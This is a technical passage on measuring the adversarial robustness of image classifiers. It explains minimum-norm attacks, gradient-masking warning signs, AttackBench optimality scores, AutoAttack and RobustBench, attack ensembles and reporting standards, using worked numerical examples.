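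Adding adversarial training gave a more convincing gain. Accuracy was 36.3% under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone, and 32.4% under Square Attack, compared with 19.6%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the gain. Measuring distances would still require minimum-norm attacks, ideally with some runs that start from the transferred examples.

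### Warning signs and remedies

No set of checks can replace a proof, but several cheap ones expose a bad measurement:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest change is still shrinking when the run ends | Too few steps | Double the number of steps until the median distance stops falling |
| Restarts give different sizes for the same image | The search stops at different local minima | Keep the smallest result for each image, add restarts and try a different solver |
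| A label-only attack finds a smaller change than a gradient attack | Gradient masking | Use a logit loss or DLR, replace steps that have no gradient with smooth approximations, and start the gradient attack from the label-only result |
| Changes made on another model work better than direct ones | Gradient masking | Use the transferred images as starting points |
| The attack fails even at very large budgets | Gradient masking or a fault in the code | Test the attack on an undefended model, then inspect the gradients and the loss on single images |

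Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence than it seems, because different random first steps can all lead to the same perturbation even when a smaller one exists. An attack can also start from images of other classes, as the Brendel–Bethge attack does, and approach the decision boundary from the other side.

The large-budget test has an exact form under ℓ∞. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is right for at most 10% of CIFAR-10 test images. If an attack leaves 40% accuracy at this budget, it has missed misleading changes for at least 30% of the images.

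## Comparing attacks and ranking models

The distances that a minimum-norm attack finds determine a model's robustness–perturbation curve. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered images, drops by one image's share of the test set at each distance, and reaches zero at the largest.

### Two models on five images

Suppose an attack finds these distances for two models that classify all five unaltered images correctly:

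| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

These distances give the following robust accuracies:

| Budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

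At a budget of 0.3, A leads by 100% to 60%, but at 0.8, B leads by 60% to 0%.

The area under the curve summarises the results at all budgets. Each image adds a strip one fifth high and as long as its distance, so the area equals the mean distance. The area is 0.56 for A and 0.68 for B, so B ranks higher.

The area still depends on the evaluator's choice of cut-off, because it gives every budget the same weight, including budgets too large to be of interest. With a cut-off of 0.5, the areas are 0.48 for A and 0.36 for B, and A is ahead. The two areas are equal when the cut-off is about 0.83.

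### Scoring attacks against the best known result

The same curves can be used to compare attacks. On the same model, a lower curve means a stronger attack. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench for this purpose, because designers had been testing their new attacks on different models, with different code and amounts of computation.

AttackBench allows every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counts them. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful change found during the run, since some implementations return only the last image they produced.

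Fixed-budget attacks don't search for the smallest perturbation, so AttackBench runs them ten times per image and divides the 2,000 passes among the runs. It doubles the perturbation budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, then bisects between them.

The reference is the smallest change that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. If ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, an attack's optimality is:

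(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the reference curve)

Both areas cover perturbation sizes from zero to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial example below ε₀ scores zero.

If model A's distances are the reference, ε₀ is 0.7 and the reference area is 0.56. Another attack finds distances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the first four images and fails on the fifth. The failure counts as 0.7, the end of the range, so the attack's area is 0.60 and its score is (0.7 − 0.60)/(0.7 − 0.56), or 71%.

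One unusually robust image can inflate this score. If the fifth image had a reference distance of 7.0 instead of 0.7, the same attack would score 99.2%, even though it made the same errors on the first four images and still failed on the fifth. An attack can therefore score close to 100% despite sizeable errors on typical images, so the scores are best read alongside the curves.

### What AttackBench found

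The benchmark covered 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. (They give the total as 815 experiments, but their own breakdown adds up to 650.) These are the leaders by average optimality, where "targeted Auto-PGD" means Auto-PGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn:

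| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% | Auto-PGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

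Auto-PGD does well here although it is a fixed-budget attack. However, attacks with equal query counts can have different running times. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD took about three times as long as PDPGD for a gain of 0.7 points.

Averages can also hide large differences between models. An ℓ0 version of PGD averaged 66.7% on CIFAR-10, but its scores on individual models ranged from 42.6% to 91%.

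The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox version starts from five random points instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it had tried the smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. These two versions use different losses by default, though Cinà and colleagues do not show that this explains the whole gap.

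Other faults stopped attacks from running at all:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch starts out misclassified.
- DeepFool in torchattacks can crash on a batch because it looks up a class number that does not exist.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes during the projection step.

The paper announces five programming errors but describes only these three crashes.

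AttackBench ranks software implementations at their default settings, so a low rank is little evidence that the underlying method is weak. Foolbox's implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack misled CIFAR-10 models on only 38% to 43% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change, whereas Pintor and colleagues had found the same method close to the best. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it.

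### AutoAttack and the fixed-budget leaderboard

Most published comparisons of models use a single budget and AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
4. Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with up to 5,000 queries.

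Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The settings are the same for every model, so the user has nothing to tune.

The mixture matters because each attack fails on some models that other attacks break. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but fell to 0% under the targeted DLR version. Another lost no accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.4% under Square Attack.

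Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

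*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of adversarial robustness. It uses the standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for CIFAR-10 and the standard ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. To keep the results reliable, the leaderboard excludes models that have gradients that are generally zero, make randomised predictions or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. These restrictions exclude many defences that only make gradient attacks harder, but they also exclude any effective defence with one of these features.

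The leaderboard has two further safeguards. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since this suggests gradient masking. The warning was justified for one model, whose accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found with any attack.

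Fixed-budget testing gives one number that is easy to explain, and entries are comparable because the organisers run the same code with the same settings on every model. All the computation goes into testing one budget, so the estimate at that budget is hard to improve. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, adding another strong attack lowered robust accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%. The drawback is that the models' ranking can change at other budgets, as it did for A and B.

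### Ensembles that measure the whole curve

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tried to match AutoAttack's strength while measuring the whole curve. They used 17 robust models to design combinations of minimum-norm attacks and kept another 13 for testing. Of these 30 models, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. Each measurement used 1,000 images.

An ensemble of attacks keeps the smallest change that any of them finds for each image. The best single attack does not always improve an ensemble. Suppose three attacks find distances of (1.0, 1.0), (0.9, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.9) on two images. The first has the lowest mean distance, but the other two together reach (0.9, 0.9), and adding the first does not improve this. This may be why DDN, which led the ℓ2 ranking in AttackBench, is not in the new ensembles.

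The designers chose the members greedily. Starting with no attacks, they considered giving any attack, restart or targeted run between 100 and 1,000 queries. They took the option with the largest gain in average optimality on the 17 models per extra query, and repeated this until the query budget ran out. They recorded the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend the same run later.

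The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 test models:

| Comparison | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's mean optimality | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Ensemble's mean optimality | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models on which the ensemble's optimality was as high or higher | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models on which the ensemble was at least as strong at the standard budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
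| Ensemble's mean robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack's | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The clearest gain is under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 models. On one ImageNet model, the largest ensemble reduced robust accuracy at the standard ℓ2 budget from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly ahead at the standard budget. Four of the ensemble's five results there were ties, including one on a model that both methods reduced to 0% robust accuracy.

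The number of queries AutoAttack uses varies because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. It used 192 to 7,006 queries per image on the test models, so it achieved its small ℓ∞ lead with fewer queries than the 12,000-query ensemble. However, those queries give only one point on the curve.

The optimality comparison somewhat favours the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues estimated AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below one of these lines, the estimate makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The reference also comes from the pool of attacks used to build the ensembles, and that pool does not include AutoAttack. Either effect could account for part of the 0.4-point difference under ℓ∞.

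The ensembles performed almost as well on the test models as on the design models, with average optimality never differing by more than 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the selection did not overfit. However, the two groups are closely related because both include models from several of the same research papers, so the test is weaker evidence of how the ensembles would perform against an unfamiliar kind of defence.

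### How much the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models shifted in rank by at least five places across these budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places.

Some of these changes in ranking matter little. At very small budgets, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. At very large ones, nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero, so a few images can decide the order. In the study, only one pair of models changed places under ℓ∞ beyond the standard budget.

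Two CIFAR-10 models swap ranks under ℓ2 attacks, much as A and B do in the example. At the standard budget of 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ changes had 71.1% robust accuracy, and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes had 58.9%. Their curves cross at larger budgets, and the second model does slightly better on total area. The first is still the better choice for changes of up to 0.5.

The choice of norm changes the order more drastically. These are the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by area under the curve:

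| Norms used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Four of the five models do best under the norm used in their training. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 models do well under three norms, while the best ℓ∞ model is in the bottom half under the other three. The ImageNet rankings are more consistent. The same five models lead under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and four of them are also in the top half under ℓ∞. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ changes.

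### A score for defences

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues define a Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved. These distances form a curve called the defence frontier, which represents an imaginary best model. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

In the five-image example, the largest distances are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.8. Model A scores 0.56/0.8, or 70%, and model B scores 0.68/0.8, or 85%. Adding a third model with a distance of 1.5 on every image to the pool would lower these scores to 37% and 45%, even though neither A nor B had changed.

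Dividing every model's area by the same number doesn't change the models' order. As long as the attacks succeed on every image, ranking by this index is the same as ranking by mean distance. The index has a scale that is easier to read, but it still weights all budgets equally, as the mean does. Scionis and colleagues accept that a single area doesn't show where on the curve a model is strong, and advise choosing between models based on the intended use.

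The rankings barely depended on the query budget. In six of the eight combinations of norm and image collection, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and the other two showed only a tie and a few small swaps.

### Rejecting a weak model early

More queries never increase a measured distance, so they can only lower a model's measured curve. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Under their rule, an evaluator tests a new model with the 4,000-query ensemble and compares its curve with the 12,000-query curve of an established model. If the new curve is lower everywhere, the evaluator rejects the new model and saves the remaining 8,000 queries per image. If the curves are close or cross, the evaluator continues the run.

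In the ℓ∞ example, the candidate had 36.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 after 4,000 queries, and the established model had 66.7% after 12,000. The candidate's curve was lower at every budget, so attacking it with more queries could only have widened the gap.

The rule can wrongly reject a candidate, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound. Suppose the established model has a measured distance of 0.5 and the candidate 0.4. If a better attack later finds a change of 0.3 for the established model, the rejected candidate may have been the more robust of the two. This is unlikely when the gap is as wide as 30 points, unless the established model masks its gradients.

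The method's main weakness is that its pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so a model that masks its gradients can receive large distances, a high score and a misleading place on the frontier. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including Square Attack, which does not use gradients. The study's designers acknowledge the gap and say that gradient-free attacks could be added to the pool. Until then, an evaluator should add at least one.

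Every score also depends on the pool behind it. Adding a stronger attack would lower the reference and everyone's score with it.

### What a report should state

A reader can check or reuse a robustness measurement only if the report gives these details:

- **Norm.** For ℓ0, the report should also say whether it counts pixels or colour values.
- **Units.** A distance of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Small differences matter too: Croce and Hein list models tested at 8/255 separately from those tested at 0.031, which is 7.9/255.
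- **Image set.** The report should name the collection, the image size, the number of images and how the evaluator chose them. AttackBench identifies each image by a digital fingerprint, so that later tests can use exactly the same ones. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, a robust accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.
- **Attacks and query budget.** This includes the library and version, the loss, the number of restarts and whether the count covers both forward and backward passes.
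- **Success rate with no limit on size.** It should be close to 100%.
- **The whole curve.** A file of per-image distances is better still, because anyone can then calculate robust accuracy at any budget or combine the results with those of another attack.
- **Failures.** The report should give their number and confirm that they count as infinite distances.
- **Images already misclassified.** Leaving out their zero distances changes the result. If a model misclassifies two of ten images and the other eight have distances of 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0, the mean is 0.52 over all ten and 0.65 over the eight. Either figure is usable if the report says which one it is and gives the accuracy on unaltered images.
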